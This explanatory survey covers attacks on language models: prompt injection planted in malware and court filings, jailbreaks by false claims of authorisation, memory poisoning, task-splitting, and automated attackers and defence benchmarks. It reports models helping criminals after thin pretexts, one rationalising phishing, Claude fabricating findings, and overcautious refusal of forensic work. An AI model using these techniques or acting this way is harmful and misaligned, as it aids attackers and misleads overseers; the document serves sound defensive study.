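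In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a report for Cisco's security research group Talos, Fetterman (2026) examined 84 samples from four families of such malware, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The oldest family, FRUITSHELL, gives an attacker remote control of a computer. In a comment in the file, its author told AI models that the file only generated prime numbers and needed no analysis, though it contains no code that does so. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine unrelated scripts by at least four authors, much as jailbreak prompts spread on Reddit.

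The best techniques changed the analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35 percent of Talos's test runs. That is unreliable, but a comment takes almost no effort to add and doesn't affect how the malware runs. The phishers who stretched logos also relied on an easy technique that works only some of the time.

Fetterman points out that the text must be readable to influence a model, so defenders can always search for it. This holds when the model receives only text that other software has extracted from the file. An AI analyst that can decrypt material itself, as Grok did, might read instructions that the search missed. Fetterman also advises developers to build their tools so that the model treats text in a file as evidence and never as an instruction. Willison wanted this separation in 2022, and no one has found a way to guarantee it inside the model.

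At least one spyware author has instead tried to make the model refuse to analyze the spyware. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes a file that begins with fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. The computer skips this text when it runs the program, but a language model that reads the file from the top may stop there because its safety training taught it to avoid these subjects.

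Hiding such text takes no criminal expertise and little knowledge of computers. Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, describes a case from August 2026 in which a person suing without a lawyer hid instructions to AI tools in court filings. After being caught, the plaintiff hid more instructions in later filings. A year before the case, a Louisiana judge, Scott Schlegel, had warned that white text on a white page could bias the summary a court's software produces without the judge seeing the text. When lawyers tried hidden text on several models, some flagged it and others did not.

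## What criminals and professional testers do in practice

Companies pay people to attack their own AI products, a practice called red teaming. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. At first it mainly looked for ordinary security flaws and ways to make classifiers give wrong answers. After the company released Bing Chat in February 2023, the team increasingly tested chatbots and assistants that can use other software. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned from more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024.

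### Microsoft's case against gradients

One of the team's eight lessons is that "you don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". Basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. A gradient search takes a lot of computing power and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial products don't allow. Products also include filters, databases and other software besides the model, so an attacker may do better by combining weaknesses in several parts.

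In one operation, the testers wrote prompts in a language that is rare in training data to identify the product's internal functions. They then planted instructions in material the product would read, which made it write a script that used those functions and sent out users' private data. The testers wrote all of these prompts by hand. Someone who had studied only the model would have missed most of the steps in this attack.

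Other operations were simpler still. In one, the testers placed harmful instructions as text on top of a picture and gave it to a vision-language model. The model usually refused such requests when they were typed as text, but often complied when they were in the picture. The testers didn't need to make the changes invisible, because nobody else had to look at the image. They broke into another product with a malicious video file that exploited an outdated video-processing program, a well-known kind of flaw unrelated to the AI model.

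Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that handmade jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than adversarial suffixes, despite researchers' attention to suffixes. They offer no count, but other evidence supports the claim. The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected in 2023 were mostly long passages of readable text, and the security company Bitsight found jailbreak prompts from 2023 still circulating among criminals three years later.

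They explain attackers' choices by cost, as the 2022 phishing study did. Jailbreaking most models is cheap, so attackers have no reason to pay for an expensive method. If that is right, attackers will keep to cheap methods only as long as those work. Once developers block them, a long computer search might become worthwhile against a valuable target.

The lesson rests on the team's professional judgement. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no success rates and don't say how often the team tried gradient-based attacks. They recommend starting with simple techniques because real attackers are more likely to use them, but testers who follow this advice will mostly find simple weaknesses. They also credit the phishing study with observing that real attackers "prompt engineer", although the phishers in that study wrote no prompts and mostly altered logos and company names. The team also automates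 some of its work, relying heavily on PyRIT, its own software for generating and sending attacks in bulk.

### Prompt logs from attackers' computers

Criminals rarely explain their methods, but the coding assistants they use, such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, log the user's prompts on the computer where they run. Some attackers accidentally exposed these logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, and researchers at Cisco's Talos group collected them. Biasini (2026) describes the findings in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*

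Most of these people wanted the model's help against someone else, for example to write malware, run a scam or find flaws in a website, and were not trying to harm the model or its users. Getting past the guardrails was one step in a larger job, and usually an easy one. In the cases the Talos researchers saw, the user usually claimed to have permission and the model complied. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or trickery.

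Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports that attackers most often claimed to own the system they were attacking. Others described the work as a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, or as a capture-the-flag contest, in which people practise hacking on systems built for it. One Chinese-speaking user repeatedly said the task was part of such a contest while the assistant worked on live surveillance-camera services, where it found recordings that anyone could reach without an account.

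In one bulk-mail operation, an unsupported claim was enough to overcome the model's objections. The operator wanted to send a "privacy policy update" to tens of millions of addresses, partly to learn which ones were still active. The model objected that many of the recipients had never signed up for the service and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator said they were old users of the site, the model accepted this and wrote that "the ethical question evaporates". It also offered an excuse of its own, suggesting that the names of other companies on the mailing lists were only internal labels, although the operator had elsewhere described those lists as separate audiences.

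Some users saved their argument so they didn't have to repeat it. A Russian-speaking fraudster wrote into the assistant's long-term memory that all targets were "pre-approved" and that the assistant should not refuse on ethical grounds. The software then supplied this text in every later session.

The operators of Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into companies, divided each attack among more than a dozen AI agents with 15 separate sets of instructions. One agent might only gather information about a company, while another tested passwords. No agent received the whole plan, so no single request looked like a complete attack. Biasini calls this the toolkit's core evasion technique. It partly conflicts with the finding that attackers used nothing sophisticated, because the organisation was elaborate. But the instructions themselves were ordinary and neutrally worded, and Talos found little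 or no sign that the models resisted.

In other cases, models refused. A Spanish-speaking attacker spent a long time trying to talk one model into probing apps on the messaging service Telegram, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. Another model objected to helping an inexperienced user flood websites with traffic, but only after it had built the basic tools. That user eventually controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

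### Honest testers make the same requests

Such thin stories are often true, so a model that accepts them is not always wrong. Companies hire security workers to break into their systems, and these workers ask an assistant to scan a site, guess passwords or write an attack that proves a flaw is real. Talos found one user with a genuine private bug bounty assignment, who had listed the permitted targets and the payment for each type of flaw. The model helped produce more than 40 documented findings, though a criminal could have written many of the same requests.

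This is the dual-use difficulty. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to attack a website and all say they have permission, but ten of them are lying. The claim does nothing to separate the two groups. By Bayes' rule,

P(honest | claim) = P(claim | honest) × P(honest) / P(claim)

If everyone makes the claim, P(claim | honest) and P(claim) are both 1, so the chance that a user is honest stays at 99 percent. A model that helps everyone helps 990 honest workers and ten criminals. Refusing everyone is better only if the average criminal would do more than 99 times as much harm as the average honest user would do good.

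Evidence that is harder to fake would improve the odds. If every honest worker could show a written contract but only two of the ten liars could forge one, asking for it would stop the other eight without turning away any honest workers. In practice, some honest workers would not have the contract available, and a chatbot can't easily check whether a document is real.

Models in the logs sometimes asked for proof of authorisation, but inconsistently. One assistant refused to attack a company's website for a Portuguese-speaking user without written authorisation. In other sessions with the same user, password attacks followed a short statement such as "it's my own site". Even the Talos researchers could not decide whether this person was a consultant or a criminal, and some of the work looked legitimate.

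Nick Biasini told Axios that "the models are in a tough spot" because they have to support people who do security work for a living. In an interview for IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, he found it hard to see how models could help legitimate researchers while keeping criminals out. Stricter refusals also hurt defenders. During a breach at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, an example of what Cisco Talos calls the "safety penalty".

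### Spies who posed as security testers

A well-funded group used the same story a year before the Talos report. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

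The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play, but here the humans did the pretending, whereas prompts such as DAN ask the model to pretend to be someone else. Like the Hephaestus operators, they also split the attack into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims.

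The attackers used the false story to start the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them over the next ten days. A pattern across thousands of requests can reveal a purpose that is hidden in each one, but in this case it did so only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

A state-sponsored group presumably had the resources for a gradient search, but it may have had little reason to try one, because Claude's weights are private and suffixes built on open models have transferred poorly to recent Claude models. Its decision to lie to Claude is evidence that lying was more practical, but it doesn't show that such groups lack the skill for other methods. Anthropic does not report how often Claude refused before the lie worked.

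### Novices and skilled users

If simply claiming to have permission is enough, getting past the guardrails takes almost no skill, but using the model's help well takes more. In the Talos logs, novices built working but limited malicious programs and lacked the knowledge to improve them, while skilled users pushed the models to produce complex tools. Biasini concludes that attackers' existing skill largely determined what they gained from AI.

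One inexperienced user asked a model to find serious flaws of every kind at once, didn't suggest where to look, and told it to "be creative" when the results disappointed. The Portuguese-speaking user, a more capable tester but a weak programmer, had an assistant try about 1.9 million passwords on a site, and none worked. The bulk-mail operator understood email well but not software, and the signatures that prove an email's origin were broken for the whole period covered by the logs. Much of the model's work was repairing problems it had caused earlier.

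The useful expertise in these cases was in email or computer networks rather than machine learning. The winners of the 2021 phishing contest had likewise relied on their knowledge of phishing.

A case from June 2026 suggests that novices can nevertheless do serious damage. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an inexperienced attacker who broke into 14 companies while the AI agents did most of the work. The attacker's inexperience still showed in obvious gaps, but it did not protect the companies. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares a year of attacks investigated by Anthropic with a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques. It questions the traditional assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication is a good measure of risk.

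### How far to trust this evidence

The Talos logs come from people who left their prompts exposed by mistake. Careful attackers are less likely to do this, especially if they have an unusual technique to protect. Biasini does not state how many logs the team collected or what share of harmful requests the models refused. The statement that most attackers got what they wanted could describe a model that almost never refuses or one that refuses half the time but complies when the user tries again.

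The cases also vary in how much they show about guardrails. A French-speaking attacker used AI to build a tool for stealing passwords and other credentials. The tool had a list of 9,180 internet addresses to attack and collected data from 54 targets. Talos recovered none of the attacker's conversations with AI, so the case doesn't show whether the attacker had to persuade a model to help.

However, the logs are better evidence of whether attackers used gradient search than the phishing pages of 2022, where a stretched logo could have been made by a person or by a gradient search. The logs contain the prompts themselves, so an unreadable suffix from a gradient search would stand out, and Biasini mentions none.

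Microsoft and Cisco both have a commercial interest in AI security. Microsoft offers Azure Prompt Shield, which screens prompts for attacks. Cisco used its assessment tool, AI Defense, in a 2025 study of open models covered by IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025). Biasini's advice to companies, "Don't trust model guardrails", suits a company that sells additional protection. These interests are a reason to be cautious about claims of how weak the guardrails are, but less of a reason to doubt that the attacks were simple, since sophisticated attackers would help sell security products just as well.

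Independent tests of such products are hard to arrange. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, Palit and Woods (2025) identified 13 tools that filter a language model's inputs or outputs, but could evaluate only seven because several owners of closed products did not take part.

Palit and Woods's study also shows how a finding about attackers can limit later research. They left adversarial suffixes out of their tests because these require expertise and computing power, citing the phishing study's argument about cost. That is reasonable for a test of everyday threats, but if researchers stop testing suffixes because criminals don't seem to use them, they won't learn whether the products would stop a criminal who did.

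### How official lists of attacks changed

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has revised its classification of attacks on AI several times. In a draft from March 2023, Oprea and Vassilev named three main types: evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy. The draft came out more than three months after ChatGPT, but it had no chapter on generative AI and no section on prompt injection. Its introduction discussed large language models mainly as a threat to privacy, because they might repeat personal information from their training data.

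The edition of January 2024 added a chapter on generative AI, with sections on direct and indirect prompt injection. By March 2025, that chapter had grown again and included a short section on agents. The contents pages show how much space each edition gave to the two kinds of system:

| Edition | Pages on attacks on predictive AI | Pages on attacks on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 draft | 27 | No separate chapter |
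| January 2024 | 29 | 15 |
| March 2025 | 30 | 21 |

The new material therefore supplemented the old. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues list role-play and other manual methods for attacking chatbots alongside gradient searches and attacks written by other language models. They also note that most industrial uses of AI still involve predictive systems, so attacks on classifiers remain relevant regardless of what researchers prefer to study.

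The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, or OWASP, is best known for its ranking of security risks in web applications. It published a separate top ten for software built on language models in August 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*. Later editions changed the order considerably. The table combines the 2025 ranking, from HackerOne's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025*, with the 2026 ranking, from Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*:

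| Risk | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| System prompt leakage (2026: hidden context exposure) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |

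Prompt injection has come first in every edition. Criminals use it too, if figures from the security company CrowdStrike are right. ITPro reports that CrowdStrike found attackers had put malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations, to generate commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. Disclosure of sensitive information rose from sixth in 2023, as Tripwire notes, to second in the 2025 edition. Excessive agency, or giving a model more power to act than it needs, climbed three places in 2026, as more companies used agents.

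The OWASP rankings cover only software built on language models, so they cannot show a move away from altered images. They also provide little information about how attackers find their prompts, since an adversarial suffix and a sentence typed by hand would presumably both count as prompt injection.

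## Attacks in plain language found by machine

A prompt that reads as if a person wrote it can come from a computer search. An early example is PAIR, one of the methods that Zeng and colleagues compared with their persuasive prompts. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, which was designed to produce readable prompts, as people do, but to run automatically, as a gradient search does.

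### One model attacks another

In PAIR, one language model, the attacker, proposes a prompt, and the target answers it. A judge model then classifies the answer as harmful or not. If it isn't harmful, the attacker uses the answer and the verdict to revise the prompt. This repeats until the judge classifies an answer as harmful or the attacker runs out of attempts.

Suppose the target is the film chatbot that must keep endings secret. The attacker might first claim to be a critic who needs the last scene for a review. The chatbot replies that it can't spoil a new release. The attacker then tries a prompt in which the film is fifty years old and everyone has seen it.

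The attacker's context includes the whole exchange, but the target receives each prompt in a new conversation. A successful prompt therefore works by itself, and anyone can copy it. The loop needs only black-box access. Chao and colleagues still chose the general approaches themselves, giving the attacker three sets of instructions based on logical appeals, endorsements by authorities and role-play.

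PAIR used at most 90 queries for each of 100 harmful requests. It succeeded on 88 percent of the requests with Vicuna, 73 percent with Google's Gemini Pro and 48 percent with GPT-4, but on 4 percent or less with Llama 2 and Claude. The GCG suffix search used about 256,000 queries per request on Vicuna and succeeded on 56 percent.

The readable prompts also transferred better to some models. Of the prompts that PAIR found on Vicuna, 27 percent worked on GPT-4 and 25 percent on Gemini Pro, while only 4 percent of the suffixes worked on each. But the suffixes did slightly better on GPT-3.5.

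PAIR no longer performs well, though later attacks still use its loop. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports that PAIR succeeded only 2 percent of the time on GPT-4o, while the strongest method in the same comparison always succeeded.

### What reinforcement learning adds

PAIR's attacker adapts during a search, but its weights never change, so it starts from scratch with each request. In reinforcement learning, the developer lets the attacker make many attempts, rewards it for each success, and adjusts its weights to make similar attempts more likely. The trained attacker can then apply what it learned to requests it has never seen.

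An attacker that is rewarded for success may find one good trick and repeat it. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observe in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that earlier automated methods produced either varied attacks or effective ones, but rarely both. Developers who want to repair many weaknesses need attacks that are both varied and effective.

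Training also stalls if the attacker never succeeds. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, explain why. Their training method compares a group of K prompts written for the same task, and it learns nothing if all of them fail or all of them succeed. If each prompt has a chance s of success, the chance that a group is useful is

1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

If each of the ten prompts in a group has a 10 percent chance of success, 65 percent of groups are useful, but if the chance is one in 10,000, only about 0.1 percent are. Yin and colleagues' untrained attacker had almost no chance of success against the leading models they chose, and two earlier training methods achieved nothing against them.

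Their solution was to train the attacker on weaker models first and move it to a stronger one once it could sometimes succeed there. They tested it on prompt injection, using 560 cases in which an AI agent reads planted text while it shops, handles code or does everyday tasks. The attacker was a small open model with black-box access. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in 93.8 percent of cases on GPT-5.6 Luna and 45.0 percent on GPT-5.6 Terra. It also succeeded in 47.3 percent of cases on GPT-6 Luna, a model it had not been trained on. Leaving one intermediate model out of the training sequence cut the success rate on Terra to 1.6 percent.

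### Twelve defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against several kinds of attacker. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of old attacks or a general search method that took no account of the defence. Athalye and colleagues had warned against such testing in 2018.

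Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defence, so the attacks were not all tested against the same defences. They tested gradient search against only one, a prompt meant to protect against jailbreaks, and it succeeded 96 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98 percent of the time against the same defence and every time against three others. The team still considers gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommends methods that work directly with words.

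Against the other eight defences, the researchers used a search that resembles PAIR but keeps a pool of promising attacks. One language model rewrites attacks from the pool, and another scores the results. Human testers also attacked these eight defences.

The table shows results for seven of the eight on agents that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template that does not adapt to the defence. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

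| Defence | Fixed attack | Search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks to separate trusted from outside text) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0% | 89% | 58% |
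| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The fixed attack was a poor measure of the agents' security. It never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search succeeded 75 percent of the time on the same undefended model.

### What the filters cost

Three of the four filters are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. A filter is easy to add because the chat model doesn't have to change. But the filter is also a neural network, and an attacker can search for text that fools both it and the model behind it. The attacks that got through often looked like routine office messages, which a filter could not block without also blocking many harmless ones.

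PIGuard, the most protective filter, cut the search's success rate from 100 to 71 percent. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74 to 39 percent, one of the two largest drops among the filters. PromptGuard barely changed either rate.

These results may understate the value of filters in practice. The search had access to the filter's confidence score for each message, which outsiders usually can't see, and could make up to 800 attempts. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers, who are the most common kind in the criminal logs from 2026.

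They left out defences in which the agent plans all its actions before it reads any outside text. Planted instructions would nearly always fail against such an agent, because they arrive too late to change the plan. But the design suits only some tasks, because an agent that has to read an email to find out what to do can't plan everything beforehand.

### Human testers and the search

For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. At least one participant beat each challenge. The participants collectively succeeded in all 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them.

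That comparison favours people, because many participants attempted each scenario while the search ran only once. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 percent, about two scenarios more than the search, which did better than the other two people. By late 2025, the search was roughly as good as a strong individual but much worse than many people's combined attempts.

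In research on images, by contrast, simple gradient methods had broken defences far better than any person could. Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers then treated language models as if they were image classifiers. They argue that testing language models is more like ordinary computer security, where people still find most new attacks. Their search supports this view in one respect, because the team noticed no strategy among its attempts that people had not already described. Those attempts included encodings, other languages and fake system messages.

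Nine months later, on 15 July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an internal model built to attack its other models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). Its result was very different. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of test scenarios and human testers in 13 percent, according to *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. In one test, GPT-Red got an AI agent running a vending machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. By 2025, OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its browser agent, as *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains.

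InternetUA doesn't report how many people attempted each scenario or for how long. This matters because, as the 2025 competition showed, a crowd can succeed at every task even when most of its members fail. Still, a gap of 84 to 13 is hard to explain only by how successes were counted, and suggests that trained attackers had overtaken typical human testers at prompt injection.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which attacker and defenders learn at the same time. The training rewarded GPT-Red for causing failures and the defending models for resisting them. *Chasing Moving Targets* (2025), which has a single model alternate between the two roles, explains why both sides should learn together. An attacker trained against a fixed defender learns only that defender's flaws, and a defender trained against a fixed attacker learns only to resist that attacker.

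OpenAI also used GPT-Red in training its products. The company says GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on its hardest test of direct prompt injection as its best model from four months earlier. Yin and colleagues later used a small open model to successfully attack two other GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra. Their attacks used indirect injection, so the results don't contradict each other, but a low failure rate against one attacker is weak evidence that a model will resist another.

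### Reasoning models as attackers

Training an attacker takes expertise and computing power, but some models can attack others without that training. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver gave four reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak another model, then left them to plan and hold the conversation. They tested 70 harmful requests on nine target models, in conversations of up to ten turns. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, the most compliant model gave a fully harmful answer to only about 4 percent of them.

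Hagendorff and colleagues report a headline success rate of 97.14 percent, which means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm score. Results varied widely by attacker and by target. Across all nine targets combined, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90 percent of the requests and Qwen3 235B on 13 percent. The four attackers together got a fully harmful answer from Claude 4 Sonnet on only two requests, compared with 63 for DeepSeek-V3.

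Qwen3 often failed because it revealed its strategy to the target or lost track of its role as the attacker. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes stopped on ethical grounds, but only after it had obtained a harmful answer. An attacking model's own safety training can therefore interfere with its attacks.

The attacking models relied mainly on flattery and on claims that the request was for education or research. Most of these tactics were already in their instructions. As in the search by Nasr and colleagues, the models repeatedly tried new wordings of tricks that people had invented.

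Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking has become inexpensive and open to non-experts. The 2024 warning about millions of ordinary users now extends to those who aren't persuasive, since they can ask a model to do the persuading. The attacking model may not need to be large either. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, cites models trained as attackers that jailbroke much larger models. These attackers had about a billion internal numbers (parameters), which is tiny by current standards.

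### From open models to leading ones

An attacker can search for attacks on an open model, where no company monitors the attempts, and then use them on a closed one. Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues did this in *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) with invented conversations that lead up to a harmful request. They used a language model to rewrite the conversations and kept those that drew more harmful answers from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Then they tried the 40 strongest attacks, unchanged, on closed models. A judge model rated the answers as nearly complete or better for 28 of the 40 attacks on GPT-5, 28 on Gemini 3 Flash, seven on Claude Opus 4.7 and six on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

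The suffixes that Hofer and colleagues built on a small Qwen model worked less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5. Readable attacks probably transfer better because other models can understand them too, but these two studies can't show how much better. One tested jailbreaks and the other tested prompt injection. The open model in the first study was also far larger than the Qwen model and came from the same company as GPT-5.

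Readable attacks do not transfer to every model. *Heads of Security* (2026) trained attackers on the smaller gpt-oss-20b and tried them on other models. The best one succeeded 91 percent of the time on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but none exceeded 3 percent on Claude Haiku 4.5 or the GPT-5 models tested when those models reasoned at medium effort. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite resisted every attack at medium effort, but at low effort attacks succeeded up to 45 percent of the time. *SoK* (2026), a survey with its own measurements, found that even the attack that transferred best worked on other models only about 43 percent of the time.

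How well an attack transfers to other models depends partly on the model it was developed against. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition that produced 44 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. These attacks worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on every other model, while none of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) found a similar pattern with trained attackers. An attacker trained against a weakly defended model succeeded 42 percent of the time on unfamiliar models, compared with 72 percent for one trained against the better-defended gpt-oss-20b. Attackers can therefore use a well-defended open model to practice for attacks on other models.

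### Judging whether an attack worked

To tell whether a jailbreak worked, a person or a program has to decide whether the model's answer is harmful, whereas a wrong label is enough to show that an attack on an image classifier worked.

Chao and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters. Three experts labeled 100 prompts and answers, and the researchers compared six automated judges with the experts' majority verdict. The last column of the table applies each judge's error rates to 100 answers, 50 of which are harmful.

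| Judge | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Successes reported (true number: 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7% | 16% | 54.5 |
| Fixed rules from the GCG paper | 16% | 23% | 53.5 |
| Classifier from a 2023 contest | 30% | 11% | 40.5 |
| Llama Guard | 47% | 7% | 30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 51% | 7% | 28 |
| BERT classifier | 74% | 4% | 15 |

The same attack could thus have a success rate of 15 or 54.5 percent. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard as their judge because it is open and rarely flags harmless answers, so their figures for PAIR are probably too low. They reported 4 percent for Llama 2, while Zeng and colleagues got 30 percent with the same method, using different requests and GPT-4 as the judge.

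A search makes errors of this kind more serious because it looks for whatever the judge rewards. One attacker trained by Nasr and colleagues learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score without showing a real weakness in the defence. For this reason, they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that such difficulties have made the field harder to advance. They point out that researchers had struggled for a decade with small changes to images, a problem with a clear goal and a clear limit on the attacker, and that problems with language models have neither. Two of the four researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*.

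Researchers working on images had to limit how much an attacker could change, because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an attack. A chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the prompt looks like, so an attacker may use any prompt. Researchers therefore have no standard set of attacks to search or to prove a defence against.

Using one language model to judge whether another's answers are harmful makes the test partly circular. A defence that includes a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers that the judge misses. Human judges are not always better, because most people can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Companies also change closed models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

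Rando and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, and that real security was always this messy. They accept that attacks on real products are worth publishing when the harm is clear, but recommend that scientific work focus on smaller, precisely defined problems. They argue that researchers who can't solve these are unlikely to solve the vaguer ones.

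Another reply is that companies can combine safeguards until failures are rare. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, trained on synthetic examples, are part of this approach. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems protect users, but object that outsiders can't test them rigorously when companies keep the details secret.

Rando and colleagues think newer models probably resist the average attack better, but they see little improvement against the strongest attacks. The evidence from 2026 fits this view fairly well. Old jailbreaks and copied suffixes mostly fail on leading models, while an attacker trained for the purpose can still succeed. But Rando and colleagues' claim that the best attacks often come from human experts and "cannot be found via optimization" now looks too strong, given the results of GPT-Red and of Yin and colleagues.

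Both of those successes were in prompt injection, where the goal is often exact. Software can check whether an agent sent an email or changed a price, and it doesn't have to judge how harmful the text was. A clear result gives reinforcement learning a reliable reward, which may be why trained attackers have done well there. But the automatic check in the 2025 competition sometimes failed, and human judges had to settle the appeals.
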